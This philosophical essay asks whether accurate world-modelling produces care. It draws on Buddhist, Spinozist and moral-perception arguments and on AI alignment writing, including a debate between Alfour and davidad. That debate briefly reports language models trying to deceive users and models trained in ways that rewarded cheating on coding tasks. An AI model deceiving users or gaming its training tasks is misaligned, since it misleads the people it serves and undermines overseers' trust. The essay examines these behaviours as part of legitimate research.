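# Does an accurate model of the world lead a mind to care about what depends on what?

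## The question and the three claims inside it

Moral philosophers, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked how understanding the world bears on caring about what is in it. A mind that predicts well must track how things depend on one another, and some of those things are living beings whose lives depend on what that mind does. The dispute is over whether tracking this dependence leads the mind to care at all about those beings.

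Suppose an agent, either a person or a machine, controls the gates of a reservoir. From years of readings, it has learned how the lake rises with rain and falls with each release. Then it learns that a village downstream depends on the water it releases. It can now predict that the village's cisterns will run dry if it keeps the gates shut for nine days. Does that knowledge give it any reason to care?

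"Reason" has two senses here. In the first, there is a reason to open the gates if leaving the village dry would be wrong, whatever the agent wants. In the second, the agent has a reason only if something in it would motivate it to open them. Most of the argument concerns the second sense, because an agent with no inclination to open the gates will leave them shut even if it ought to open them. The question is easy if the agent already wants the villagers to live, since it can work out that they need the water and will then care about the water too. It is harder if the agent wants something else, such as revenue from electricity, and the water in the cisterns is just another quantity for it to forecast.

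Anyone who thinks that accurate prediction leads to care in the harder case needs three claims to be true:

1. Accurate prediction produces connected representations, in which what the agent knows about one thing bears on what it knows about others.
2. Connected representations contain what ethics needs: the consequences of actions, other minds, and what harms them.
3. Having that material moves the agent.

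Each claim can fail on its own. An operator could use a huge table of past gate settings to forecast the downstream gauge correctly every time, even though nothing in the table represents a village. Another could have a detailed model of how all the parts of the river affect one another, but one that includes the village only as a withdrawal of forty litres a second and leaves out thirst. A third could know about the thirst, down to which households have infants, and still leave the gates shut.

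### Models, representations and care

A world model, in the broad sense, is whatever in a mind or machine lets it predict what happens next and what its actions would change. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the engineering literature, describes compact representations of an environment from which an agent can predict how that environment will evolve. *WoW* (2025), a paper on models that learn through physical interaction, writes the prediction as a function:

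$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, p_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the present state (lake level, cisterns, weather), $a_t$ is the action (a gate setting), $p_t$ is the wider plan the action belongs to, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. Training adjusts $f$ to bring the predicted next states as close as possible to the observed ones. *WoW* adds, citing earlier work by Hafner and colleagues, that this objective "compels" the model to internalise causal relationships. It thus presents as settled the claim that accurate prediction produces connected representations.

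"Compels" is too strong. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a programmer could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without error from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game. But tic-tac-toe is tiny. No table could list every state of a river valley, so a learner with limited memory has to compress, and the most efficient compression may well be one that follows the valley's actual causes. This argument seems right about the pressure on a learner, but only experiments can show how much connected structure that pressure produces in a given network. A network that fits every reading on record may still go wrong in the first drought worse than any on record.

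A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that a mind or machine uses in prediction or choice. Li and colleagues offer a way to look for one inside a neural network. Let $w$ be the state of the world, let $\alpha$ be whatever turns the world into the network's input (for the reservoir, its gauges and cameras), and let $f_1$ be the first part of the network's computation. The network contains a model of some feature of the world if a simple function $g$, applied to its internal activity, gives the same answer as examining the world directly, which they write as $\varphi$:

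$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

If the feature is the amount of water left in the village's cisterns, $\varphi$ measures it directly. The function $g$ has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the feature itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute the feature directly from the input. If the input already includes a gauge reading of the cistern level, finding that level inside the network doesn't show that the network learned to model it. To test whether the network uses the internal state, researchers can alter it and check whether the output changes.

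Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons matched the best sentiment predictors of the time at detecting whether a reviewer was pleased. Li and colleagues treat that neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind, but note that another paper has questioned its role in the network's predictions. So training on prediction alone can lead a machine to represent something about another mind. But representing displeasure is much less than knowing what harms a person, and it does not by itself make the network care whether reviewers are pleased.

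A dependency is a relation in which one thing's state or welfare varies with another's. The level in the cisterns depends on the gates, and so does the villagers' health. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, though these matter most for the question of care. A network could therefore pass their test for cistern levels without containing any information about how its own gates affect them.

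Intrinsic care is being moved to protect or promote something for its own sake, while instrumental care is being moved to do so because something else one values depends on it. The two often lead to the same conduct. An operator that needs the villagers to maintain its gates will keep them supplied with water, and so will one that cares about the villagers themselves. If the gates no longer needed maintenance, only the second operator would still have its original reason to supply the water.

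### Rescher's grid

A set of beliefs is consistent if it contains no contradiction. It is coherent if the beliefs also support one another, so that some can be inferred from others. Queloz (2025) observes in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that consistency is easy to achieve. A collection of unrelated truths is consistent, and astronomers could make Ptolemy's system consistent again after each awkward observation by adding another epicycle, a small circle whose center moves along a planet's larger one.

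The philosopher Nicholas Rescher illustrated coherence with a tic-tac-toe grid that holds one x, in the left-hand column of the middle row. In *The Systemic Harmony of Fact*, the opening chapter of his book *Cognitive Harmony* (2005), he lists seven facts about it, which amount to these:

1. The grid holds exactly one x.
2. The x is outside the top row.
3. It is outside the bottom row.
4. It is outside the middle column.
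5. It is outside the right-hand column.
6. It lies on neither diagonal.
7. It does not occupy the middle cell of the right-hand column.

Delete fact 5. Facts 2 and 3 still put the x in the middle row, and fact 7 rules out the right-hand end of that row, so the x cannot be in the right-hand column and fact 5 is back. Now deny fact 5 instead, and move the x to the right-hand column. If it stays in the middle row, fact 7 is false. If it leaves the middle row, fact 2 or fact 3 is false, and fact 6 goes too, because the other two cells in that column are corners. (Rescher names fact 4 as a possible casualty, but an x in the right-hand column is still outside the middle one.)

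Connected representations would give the reservoir's operator the same two benefits. If it lost its reading of the cisterns, it could work out the level from past releases, the size of the fields and the days since rain. If a faulty sensor reported full cisterns in the third week of a drought, that reading would conflict with everything else the operator knew.

Rescher concludes more than the grid supports. He holds that any fact can be recovered from the rest, but fact 1 cannot, because the other six locate this x and leave open whether there is a second one. His general argument has a related weakness. He takes any number of unrelated truths and adds the statement that all of them hold, so that any member of the enlarged set can be recovered from the others. But a missing truth can be recovered only because the added statement already contains it, and a learner that has never met that truth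 will not have the added statement either. Rescher himself grants that although the truth about reality must form a system, our knowledge of it may not.

### Amodei's web of truth

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, appealed to the same idea in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in April 2024. The question was how language models could model the world comprehensively when their training data are incomplete and partly wrong. Amodei replied, in a passage that Queloz quotes, that "all the true things are connected in the world", whereas lies are "kind of disconnected". A model that learned these connections could in principle use them to fill gaps in the data and reject what does not fit.

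The remark about lies has some basis in logic. Suppose that *p* and *q* are both true, so that "*p* or not-*q*" is also true. Someone who accepts the falsehood not-*p* and keeps "*p* or not-*q*" must conclude not-*q*, and so loses a truth that may have had nothing to do with *p*. Rescher calls this Burley's principle, after the medieval logician Walter Burley. Because a falsehood has consequences everywhere, it is likely to contradict something known. Queloz gives the example of a detective who has firmly established a fact that colluding witnesses end up contradicting. But a learner that keeps the falsehood and gives up the facts will spread the error by the same inferences.

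Amodei's remark was about facts and leaves open whether truths about values cohere in the same way. Queloz argues that to a large extent they may not. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that there are many distinct values, that some of them conflict, and that no common scale settles every conflict. When two people disagree about whether Paris is west or east of Prague, one of them is mistaken, but there need not be a mistake when honesty favours telling a friend something painful and kindness favours silence. Whoever acts on one of those values still regrets sacrificing the other. If the pluralists are right, a learner cannot treat every conflict between values as a sign of error, and it has less basis for inferring values missing from its data. Utilitarians, who recognise one basic value, would deny that any such conflict is irreducible.

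How much this damages the argument from prediction to care depends on where values enter it. The villagers drink the water, they suffer without it, and the gates control whether they get it. These are facts, as closely connected as any others in the valley, but it is a value judgement that the villagers' thirst outweighs a farmer's contract for the same water. Even if the pluralists are right about values, an agent could still be right about the consequences of its actions, the minds they affect and the harm they do.

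### From knowing to being moved

Queloz argues that a question remains even if the agent also knows what the balance of values recommends. A person can see that every relevant consideration favours one course, want very much to take another, and still have to decide which to take. Queloz is writing about people who take advice from AI systems, but the reservoir's operator could be in the same position. Its model could include "the gates ought to be open" as one more true sentence, and it would still have to decide whether to open them.

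Research on empathy makes a similar distinction. Currie's *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* describes classical psychological accounts in which working out another person's needs makes targeted help possible, while an emotional component provides the motivation to help. Someone who could only work out others' needs would resemble Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, always puzzled by what others say they feel.

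Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has suggested how modelling might supply the missing component. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said that human empathy for animals, which he conceded might not be strong enough, emerges because people model others with the same circuit they use to model themselves, since that is the most efficient way to do it. If so, a good predictor with limited resources would acquire some fellow-feeling as a by-product of predicting well. This depends on the modeller being similar to what it models. Sutskever expects the AI he has in mind to be sentient, and a sentient machine might have states of its own to reuse, but a reservoir controller may have no suitable states because it has never been thirsty. Later in the conversation, he says that evolution built in people's social desires, such as the wish for good standing,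 and that he does not know how. Wanting good standing is different from empathy, but by his own account this form of caring needed something more than a good model.

### The main answers

Some writers hold that a mind that sees clearly how beings depend on one another will come to care about them. Others hold that a mind that searches far enough for the best explanation will find ethical truths the same way it finds scientific ones. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis hold that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so they treat knowing and caring as separate. An intermediate position is that a world model supplies concepts such as *person* and *harm*, and training makes the mind care about them. Still others argue that an agent that already cares about something will come to care about whatever that thing depends on.

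## The view that seeing interdependence clearly brings care

Some philosophers would argue that the reservoir's operator could not fully understand the village's thirst without having some inclination to open the gates. If it leaves them shut, they would say, it has misunderstood what a self is, how its own existence fits into the rest of nature, or what thirst means to the people who suffer it.

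### Śāntideva's argument

Śāntideva was an Indian Buddhist monk who probably lived in the late seventh and early eighth centuries. His poem the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* is a guide for the bodhisattva, a person who vows to seek awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. Its best-known argument for impartial concern comes in the chapter on meditation, in a run of verses that Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, translate and discuss. Read as a piece of reasoning, it goes roughly like this:

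1. People protect themselves from suffering but do not protect others in the same way. Their excuse is that other people's suffering does not hurt them.
2. Tomorrow's suffering does not hurt them today either, yet they guard against it.
3. They may answer that tomorrow's sufferer will be the same person. But a person is only a series of states over time and a collection of parts at any one time. A series or a collection, like an army, is not a real thing in its own right.
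4. So there is no one to whom suffering belongs, and calling some of it "mine" marks no real difference.
5. Everyone agrees that some suffering should be relieved, at least their own. Since nothing sets it apart from the rest, all of it should be.

The second step is strong, because someone who cared only about pain he could feel now would never go to the dentist before a tooth began to ache. An opponent in a Tibetan commentary that the Tsadra Foundation has put online gives the natural reply that one person's hands and feet form a single collection, and his youth and old age a single continuum, whereas two people are unconnected. The third step is meant to block that reply.

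It relies on an older Buddhist distinction between two ways of existing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva*, philosophers of the Abhidharma traditions held that only momentary things without parts exist ultimately. Anything made of parts, including a person, exists conventionally, as a product of how people think and talk.

The verses on ownerless suffering seem to be later additions to a shorter poem. Priest and colleagues attribute them to an editor who almost certainly disagreed with the original author, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Śāntideva more likely added them himself. The shorter poem's argument was that beings should protect one another because they belong to one world, just as the hand protects the foot because both belong to one body.

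This older argument is closer to what people now mean by interdependence, but it is weaker. Priest and colleagues object that the parts of a body protect one another because they form a working whole, and a number of people do not obviously form one. A hand may die if it does not help an infected foot, but a town may do very well after taking the village's water.

### Why relieve suffering that belongs to no one?

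A reader could accept the first four steps and reject the fifth, because caring about no one is as impartial as caring about everyone. If suffering belongs to no one, perhaps it matters to no one and the right response is to stop minding one's own suffering.

Another commentary from the Tsadra Foundation addresses this objection. An opponent asks why anyone should prevent suffering if no self experiences it. The commentator answers that even if there is ultimately no self, everyone in ordinary life, including the materialist philosophers, tries to avoid suffering because they do not want it. He argues that if this gives people a reason to remove their own suffering, it gives them the same reason to remove everyone's, so if they need not remove other people's, they need not remove their own.

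This argument works well against human opponents, since hardly anyone will give up avoiding pain to win a debate. But it relies on the opponent's existing aversion to pain. The doctrine of no-self only removes his excuse for limiting that aversion to his own pain. The reservoir's operator may have no such aversion, so it could agree that sufferings have no owners and are all alike without minding any of them.

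The commentator's answer also creates a problem for step 3. He appeals to ordinary life, where people exist in the conventional sense. In that sense tomorrow's dental patient is the same person as today's, so the egoist regains his excuse. If the commentator insists that persons are fictions, the egoist loses the excuse, but then it is unclear why anyone should plan for any person's welfare, even their own. The problem is worse within Śāntideva's own school, the Madhyamaka, which holds that nothing exists except conventionally. Sufferings are then no more real than sufferers, so the argument needs a reason to keep sufferings and discard sufferers. *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (2011; *anātman* is Sanskrit for "no-self") examines reconstructions by Paul Williams, Mark Siderits and John Pettit and finds that none of them works.

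Śāntideva's defenders have several replies. Harris (2018) compares him with Derek Parfit, who also denied that a person is anything more than a body and a series of connected events. Susan Wolf objected that Parfit's view implies nothing about how people should live. Harris thinks her objection also applies to Śāntideva, but that Buddhists can answer it with their claims about impermanence and suffering. If self-centred projects bring little lasting satisfaction, people have less reason to cling to them, and so less reason to favour themselves. But someone who no longer favours themselves still needs a reason to relieve other people's suffering.

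Williams argued that a reductive view of persons leads to absurdities that destroy the bodhisattva's path, though he conceded that Śāntideva could avoid them by treating persons as conventionally real. Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, points out that Williams seems to assume that conventionally real persons must be understood as separate individuals. Without that assumption, a defender of Śāntideva can again compare people to parts of one body, but must then show that people form such a whole.

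Another defence treats the verses as a meditation exercise rather than a proof. On this reading, which Priest and colleagues describe, they are like the chapter's earlier meditations on the transience of relationships and the repulsiveness of the body. The meditator already accepts that impartial concern is good and contemplates the verses until he feels that concern. This fits a chapter on meditation, although Priest and colleagues add that contemplating an argument can also be meditation. If the reading is right, it hardly matters that compassion cannot be deduced from no-self. But the meditator already wants to become compassionate, so insight is not producing care by itself.

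I think the most promising defence is that self-concern blocks a sympathy people already have. In a scripture that Śāntideva quotes, the false view of a real self is like the root of a tree. The branches and leaves dry up when the root is cut, and the reactive emotions subside when someone gives up the false view. If greed and hatred were all that stopped a person from helping, losing them would be enough. Whether people work like this is a question for psychology. A mind without any underlying sympathy would not come to care just by losing its greed and hatred.

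### Spinoza on being part of nature

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza avoids part of this difficulty by starting with agents that already want something. In his *Ethics* (1677), he argues that everything strives to persist in its own being, and that human beings are part of nature and subject to its causes like everything else. He thinks much of the conflict between people comes from confused ideas, and that someone who understands what caused an enemy's actions will hate him less.

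Spinoza argues that people who understand their situation will want for others whatever good they want for themselves. He holds that nothing in nature is more useful to a person than other people who live by reason. He also thinks the highest good is understanding, which one person can have without leaving less for anyone else. He even imagines people agreeing so fully that their minds and bodies make up, as it were, a single mind and body. This resembles the older verses of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, but Spinoza argues for it from the benefits people bring one another and the nature they share.

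The argument relies too heavily on that shared nature. Spinoza grants that animals feel but holds that people may use them as they please, because animals' nature and emotions differ from ours. On Spinoza's account, a farmer could understand exactly how his cattle depend on him and still have no reason to want their good for its own sake. An operator as different from the villagers as the farmer is from his cattle could treat the villagers the same way.

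The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who founded the deep ecology movement, drew on Spinoza to argue that as people mature, they come to identify with other living things. Some people do seem to change this way. But a person can learn that he depends on a forest without coming to identify with it. Detailed knowledge may not be enough either, since a logging company's staff may know more about the forest than anyone else.

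Spinoza held that knowledge of good and evil can restrain an emotion only insofar as that knowledge is itself an emotion, and not simply because it is true. The argument therefore depends on his wise person having feelings as well as an accurate picture of the world.

### Murdoch and McDowell on moral perception

Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher, located the failure in how people see one another. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. The woman finds her daughter-in-law common, noisy and childish, though she behaves impeccably towards her throughout. Then she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and gradually comes to see the young woman as unaffected, cheerful and youthful. Murdoch adds that the daughter-in-law may have emigrated or died, to make clear that the change is entirely in the older woman's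 mind.

Murdoch regards this as both moral progress and a gain in accuracy, because a person's vanity distorts her view of other people. She calls this way of looking "attention", a term she takes from Simone Weil, and describes it as both just and loving. But then love is part of clear sight from the beginning, as when the mother-in-law looks again because she wants to be fair.

A confidence trickster also pays close attention to people, and he may recognise a widow's loneliness before her friends do. Murdoch could reply that the trickster sees only what he can use and misses the rest of her. That is probably true of most tricksters. But if he could make more money by understanding the rest of her, he would have a motive other than love for doing so.

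John McDowell developed the idea of moral perception in two papers, *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) and *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argues that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and that this sensitivity gives her knowledge. On his account, if she sees people teasing someone shy and steps in, her view of the situation is enough to explain what she does. Saying that she *wanted* to help only restates that she saw a reason to. McDowell disagrees with David Hume, who held that no belief moves anyone without a separate desire.

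McDowell argues that an onlooker who also knows that the victim is shy, but does nothing, does not see what the kind person sees. Either he has not grasped what it means for someone to be shy, or some other desire has clouded his view. Once the kind person sees the victim's distress, the fun of joining in no longer counts as a reason at all, so she does not weigh one against the other. By the same argument, an operator that merely records "forty infants without water" does not know everything that a kind person in its place would know.

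McDowell, following Aristotle, says that the kind person got this sensitivity from her upbringing, which taught her to see situations as giving her reasons to act. A critic can reply that her parents taught her two things, to notice distress and to care about it, and that McDowell calls both perception.

McDowell denies that seeing clearly and caring can be so neatly separated. Someone with no feeling for why cruelty matters may be unable to recognise what the acts people call cruel have in common, and so would not know how to apply the word to new cases. Needing training to perceive something also doesn't show that it isn't there. Most people need some training to hear a change of key, for example, even though the key really has changed.

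I find the point about training convincing, but it makes it doubtful that McDowell's view supports those who expect care to come from accurate prediction. An operator could forecast every cistern level and every death correctly without the kind of perception McDowell describes, so training that rewarded only correct forecasts would not need to produce it. His claim about new cases can also be tested. If an outsider who was never moved by cruelty could still predict, in one unfamiliar case after another, what kind people would call cruel, then it would be possible to notice cruelty without minding it.

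### The care light cone

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, try to make care part of intelligence from the start, using definitions that apply to a bacterium as well as to a person. They define stress, their translation of the Sanskrit *duḥkha* (usually translated as "suffering"), as the difference between a system's current and optimal states. Care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the degree to which a system can identify stress and find ways to relieve it. A cell that is short of sugar and moves towards more of it shows a little of each.

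An agent's care light cone is the region of space and time that its goals can cover, drawn like the light cones of relativity theory. A bacterium's covers nearby sugar and a very short time. A dog's is larger, though a dog probably cannot care about something a hundred miles away and two months from now. Human goals can extend beyond a human lifetime. A bodhisattva who vows to help all beings everywhere has an unlimited care light cone, though their body can still reach only a few places.

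Doctor and colleagues suggest that care can grow outwards by a simple change. An agent already has sensors that monitor its own condition and a feedback loop that acts on what they report. If the sensors begin to take in other agents' states as well, the loop can start to reduce the others' stress. For the reservoir, the change might look like this:

$$S = |h - h^*| \quad\longrightarrow\quad S' = |h - h^*| + \lambda\,|c - c^*|$$

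Here $h$ is the lake level and $h^*$ is the level the operator tries to maintain, so $S$ is the operator's original stress. In the enlarged version $S'$, $c$ is the level in the village's cisterns, $c^*$ is the level at which the villagers have enough, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to a shortfall. An operator with a positive $\lambda$ will release water when the cisterns run low, even if this lowers the lake.

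A new sensor provides only $c$. Something else has to set $c^*$ and make $\lambda$ positive. If $\lambda$ is zero, the operator reads the cisterns perfectly but ignores the readings, and if $\lambda$ is negative, it prefers the village to be thirsty. Turning the sensors outwards therefore lets the operator know the village's condition, but whether the operator also cares depends on how the rest of the loop uses the reading.

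Doctor and colleagues give a biological example in which connection leads to something like care. Neighbouring cells can connect through gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly between the insides of cells. When an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell, the spike can spread to its neighbours. Nothing about the calcium shows which cell was hurt, so each cell responds as if the injury were its own. Doctor and colleagues say that the cells remain just as selfish but serve a larger self. When the connections weaken, cells can go back to treating the rest of the body as surroundings, as happens in cancer.

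But the cells cooperate because they cannot tell whose injury it is. An agent with a good model of the world knows that the villagers are thirsty and that it is not thirsty itself, and a better model would only make that difference clearer. So the example supports the view that sharing states produces concern for others. It doesn't support the view that understanding others does, and may even count against it.

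Doctor and colleagues also distinguish the care light cone from a physical light cone, which contains the states an agent could actually bring about. A chess player may long for a checkmate that needs a queen and rooks he has already lost, so that checkmate is inside his care cone but outside his physical one. Other positions are within his reach, but he never considers them because he cannot read far enough ahead. They also say that the care cone marks the limit of an agent's goals, not of what it can sense and affect. If an operator gained control of ten more dams, with sensors in every village below them, its physical cone would be much larger, but its care cone could stay the same.

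They mainly argue the reverse, that care leads to intelligence, because an agent that tries to relieve more beings' stress has to understand more. They suggest that an agent that vowed only to know everything would lack any drive to change things and might become passive. Their best point in favour of understanding leading to care is that agents model other selves with the same machinery they use to model their own, so whatever makes an agent reduce its own stress can extend to others. Sutskever's remark about human empathy rests on the same idea. This idea describes a way for care to spread, but does not show that care must spread in an agent that models the world better.

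"Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" also considers a mind that attends to everyone and wishes them harm. Māra, whom some call the Buddhist devil, wants nothing for himself and works to prevent every being's awakening. The paper accepts that his light cone is larger than an ordinary selfish person's, but argues that he only wants to keep things as they are, which takes less measuring and changing than a bodhisattva's open-ended project of helping. I doubt that it takes less, because beings keep looking for ways to awaken and Māra has to find and block each one. Even if the bodhisattva needs greater intelligence, Māra would still be a very wide-ranging mind that cares about beings only in order to thwart them.

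### Interdependence in a machine's world model

In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to AI, proposing systems built around mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. Emptiness is the recognition that goals and beliefs are provisional and depend on context. Non-duality is the recognition that the boundary between self and other is a construction, useful in practice but not fundamental. In a footnote, they attribute to Buddhist wisdom the idea that an AI that grasps interdependence "will naturally prioritize the well-being of all agents", because it will regard their well-being as necessary for its own and continuous with it. Their case for this approach is theoretical, apart from a pilot study in which they prompted a language model.

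An AI has a different reason to care about other agents if they are "necessary for" it than if they are "continuous with" it. If it needs them, its care is only instrumental. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that an AI may come to see cooperation as the most successful strategy for everyone, itself included. That may be true of a system that depends on people for electricity and repairs, but it is less obviously true of one that can maintain itself.

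Their deeper claim concerns continuity. They argue that an AI that draws no fundamental line between itself and others would treat others' suffering as equivalent to its own, and that this would be a fairly robust safeguard against deliberate harm. But the indifference objection applies here as it did to Śāntideva. If the AI gives its own suffering no weight, or doesn't suffer, then treating others' suffering as equivalent gives theirs no weight either. The AI may also have goals unrelated to anyone's welfare, and it could pursue them while regarding itself and the village as parts of one process.

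Their mathematics shows where care comes in. They work within active inference, a theory on which an agent perceives and acts so as to minimise a quantity called free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between what its model expects and what it observes. Their formula for non-duality is equivalent to this one:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln q(s,e) - \ln p(e) - \ln p(s \mid e) - \ln p(o \mid s,e,\gamma_e)\big]$$

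The agent's own states are $s$, the environment's are $e$, and the agent's observations are $o$. The function $q$ is the agent's current estimate of the states, $\mathbb{E}_{q}$ is an average weighted by that estimate, $p$ is the agent's model of how the states are related and give rise to observations, and $\gamma_e$ is its confidence in what the environment contributes to them. Because $s$ and $e$ belong to one joint estimate, the agent does not treat itself as separate from the environment. But no term represents anyone's welfare, so an agent could minimise this quantity very well and still not prefer full cisterns to empty ones.

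Laukkonen and colleagues write a separate formula for boundless care, with a new variable, $w$, for others' well-being and a new confidence term, $\gamma_w$, which they set high for signs of distress. Others' suffering then registers as an error for the AI to correct. This could produce helpful behaviour, but the AI can correct the error in two ways. It can bring the villagers water, or it can revise its expectations so that it predicts their thirst accurately. It has a reason to prefer bringing water only if its model treats the villagers' well-being as a state to bring about.

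They concede much of this. Emptiness and non-duality, they write, may remove harmful drives but may not be enough to ensure benevolent ones, so they add boundless care as a separate principle. They also describe "cold wisdom", in which a person or machine grasps non-duality as an idea but does not become compassionate. In their view, this happens because the insight has not been absorbed deeply enough.

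That explanation resembles McDowell's answer about the onlooker who does nothing, and it has the same weakness. If remaining unmoved is itself taken as proof that someone has not understood deeply enough, no example could count against the view. Its defenders would need a measure of deep understanding that does not depend on how the agent behaves. They might test how well an agent predicts what other beings will feel and do in situations new to it, and then check separately whether the agents that predict best are also the ones that help.

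## The view that a search for the best explanation finds ethical truth

The reservoir's operator might also open the gates because it discovers that it ought to, much as it once discovered how the lake responds to rain. Anyone who expects this needs three premises:

1. Some ethical claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes.
2. A mind that keeps revising its concepts, so that they explain more and conflict less, will find those truths.
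3. A mind that has found them will tend to act on them.

Philosophers call the first premise moral realism. There could be moral truths that nobody will ever find, so realism alone does not show that a search would succeed. These writers have in mind a search by inference to the best explanation, in which a thinker gathers observations, compares the explanations he can think of, and keeps the one that accounts for the most with the fewest assumptions. Most physicists came to accept atoms this way, long before anyone had an image of one.

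### Has anyone found the concept of good?

In *Dialogue*, a written conversation from 2026, Gabriel Alfour and davidad disagree about whether language models have already made such a discovery. Alfour runs projects that help people organise to slow AI development, and davidad is the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple.

Until 2012, Davidad believed that a mind superhuman in every field would also be superhuman at morality. From 2016 he doubted it, because programs like AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go better than any person, seemed to show that strategic ability can exist without moral ability. He still thinks it can, but he now holds that the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent explanations. "Good" is one of those concepts, so a mind trained only to plan well would end up with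 an improved version of it. He believes that leading models reached this point somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, when they went from merely mirroring human values to grasping a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would form because it summarises the world efficiently.

Davidad's evidence comes mostly from talking to models. He thinks that someone who has done this for more than a thousand hours can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, and that question-and-answer tests miss what that person is judging. He also cites emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples makes a model broadly harmful, as a sign that models generalise moral concepts. He concedes that models still often try to deceive their users, and blames hostile instructions and training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. He compares these models to a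 student who understands differentiation but still slips up in an exam. He says she makes different mistakes from someone who doesn't understand it, and practice helps her more.

An examiner, however, already knows the right answers. No conversation could count against davidad's view if he treats a model's kind replies as evidence that it has the concept, and its lies only as evidence that coding practice has damaged it. To make the view testable, he would have to say in advance which mistakes a model would stop making once it had the concept.

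Alfour suggests a simpler explanation: it is easier for models to learn what people think is good than what is good. He also distrusts impressions formed over a thousand hours with models. Anyone who sees one thing follow another often enough will come to expect it, whatever he believes about the source, so a person who talks mostly to a model will gradually take on its associations and tastes. Davidad admits that he would have stayed away from language models if he had only wanted to protect his own judgement.

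Both explanations predict that a model will answer well where most people agree, but they differ where most people are wrong. Suppose researchers trained a model only on texts by people who nearly all accepted slavery. If the model defended slavery, it would be mirroring its sources, but if it came to condemn slavery without further instruction, it would have corrected them. Davidad's impressions of present models cannot settle this, because the models' training texts already contain the corrections people have made.

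There is also reason to expect mirroring from a mind that learns by predicting. The operator may need the concept of fairness to forecast which farmers will complain about their share of the water. If the farmers apply the word inconsistently, the operator will forecast best by copying their inconsistency. A more consistent concept would improve its forecasts only if the farmers moved towards that concept when they thought harder.

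### What a discovery would settle

Alfour holds that neither people nor models have found a natural abstraction of good, and that moral intuitions and moral theories both fail badly outside ordinary experience. He says that if someone had found such an abstraction, it should help settle which constitutions are better, what an entity with power over everyone else should do, and how to deal with abortion, eugenics and extreme concentrations of power.

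Davidad attempts some of these. On eugenics, he condemns coercion and anything that shrinks the gene pool, but approves of voluntary choices that enlarge it. Alfour replies that coercion matters more, and that whether the pool has grown depends almost entirely on how one measures it. On abortion, davidad holds that moral weight increases as the fetus develops and becomes very great once it could survive outside the womb. Alfour objects that most babies could not survive without their parents either. Davidad does not claim to have fully grasped the concept, so the exchange does not refute him. But it looks like any other disagreement between thoughtful people, and neither has a method that would show the other to be wrong.

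Davidad asks what evidence of progress would persuade Alfour. The answer in *Dialogue* includes:

- reliable solutions to coordination problems, such as the known defects of voting systems
- knowledge of how to bring up and educate children so that they thrive
- solutions to old quandaries, such as euthanasia and prison, that become common knowledge
- an analysis of morality that dissolves much of the confusion and makes sense to most experts
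- moral guidance that works without much guilt or peer pressure

Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. Alfour thinks it irresponsible to bet humanity's future on a prediction so far from present conditions.

Alfour's list requires more than a concept of good. The farmers could all know how to divide the water fairly and still run the lake dry because each takes a little extra. Dilemmas could also dissolve for a bad reason, since if most people took moral advice from a few similar models, they would come to agree whether or not the models were right. Alfour anticipates this by excluding solutions that spread through "mass LLM psychosis", by which he means people losing their judgement to language models.

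They also disagree about where a long search would end. Davidad says that inquirers take different paths depending on which explanations they happen to think of, but will reach the same endpoint if they keep exploring. Alfour answers that many great thinkers kept exploring and did not converge, and davidad replies that he is not talking about the human scale. Alfour is more worried that nobody can keep track of all the rival explanations. He has met communists and libertarians who sincerely promise to follow the evidence, but each can accommodate an awkward fact by adding a complication to their theory. He therefore advises people to reason only about situations that differ from the real world in one or two respects.

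A larger mind could compare far more explanations than any philosopher, which answers part of this worry. But physicists converge because experiments eliminate theories, including elegant ones. If an ethical theory can fail only by being incoherent, minds that start from different places may settle on different coherent systems. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. Caligula could look for better explanations all his life without finding a contradiction in his aim.

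### The comparison with mathematics

Davidad compares ethics to computing integrals. The concept of an integral is simple, but computing one can require any of many seemingly unrelated tricks, and he expects aliens would know mostly the same ones. Alfour answers that if morals were like integrals, people would have an agreed definition, whole classes of solved problems and well-known tools for attacking others. Davidad counts the rights to life and property, the rule of law and progress in animal welfare as partial solutions. He adds that mathematicians found the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formalised the integral.

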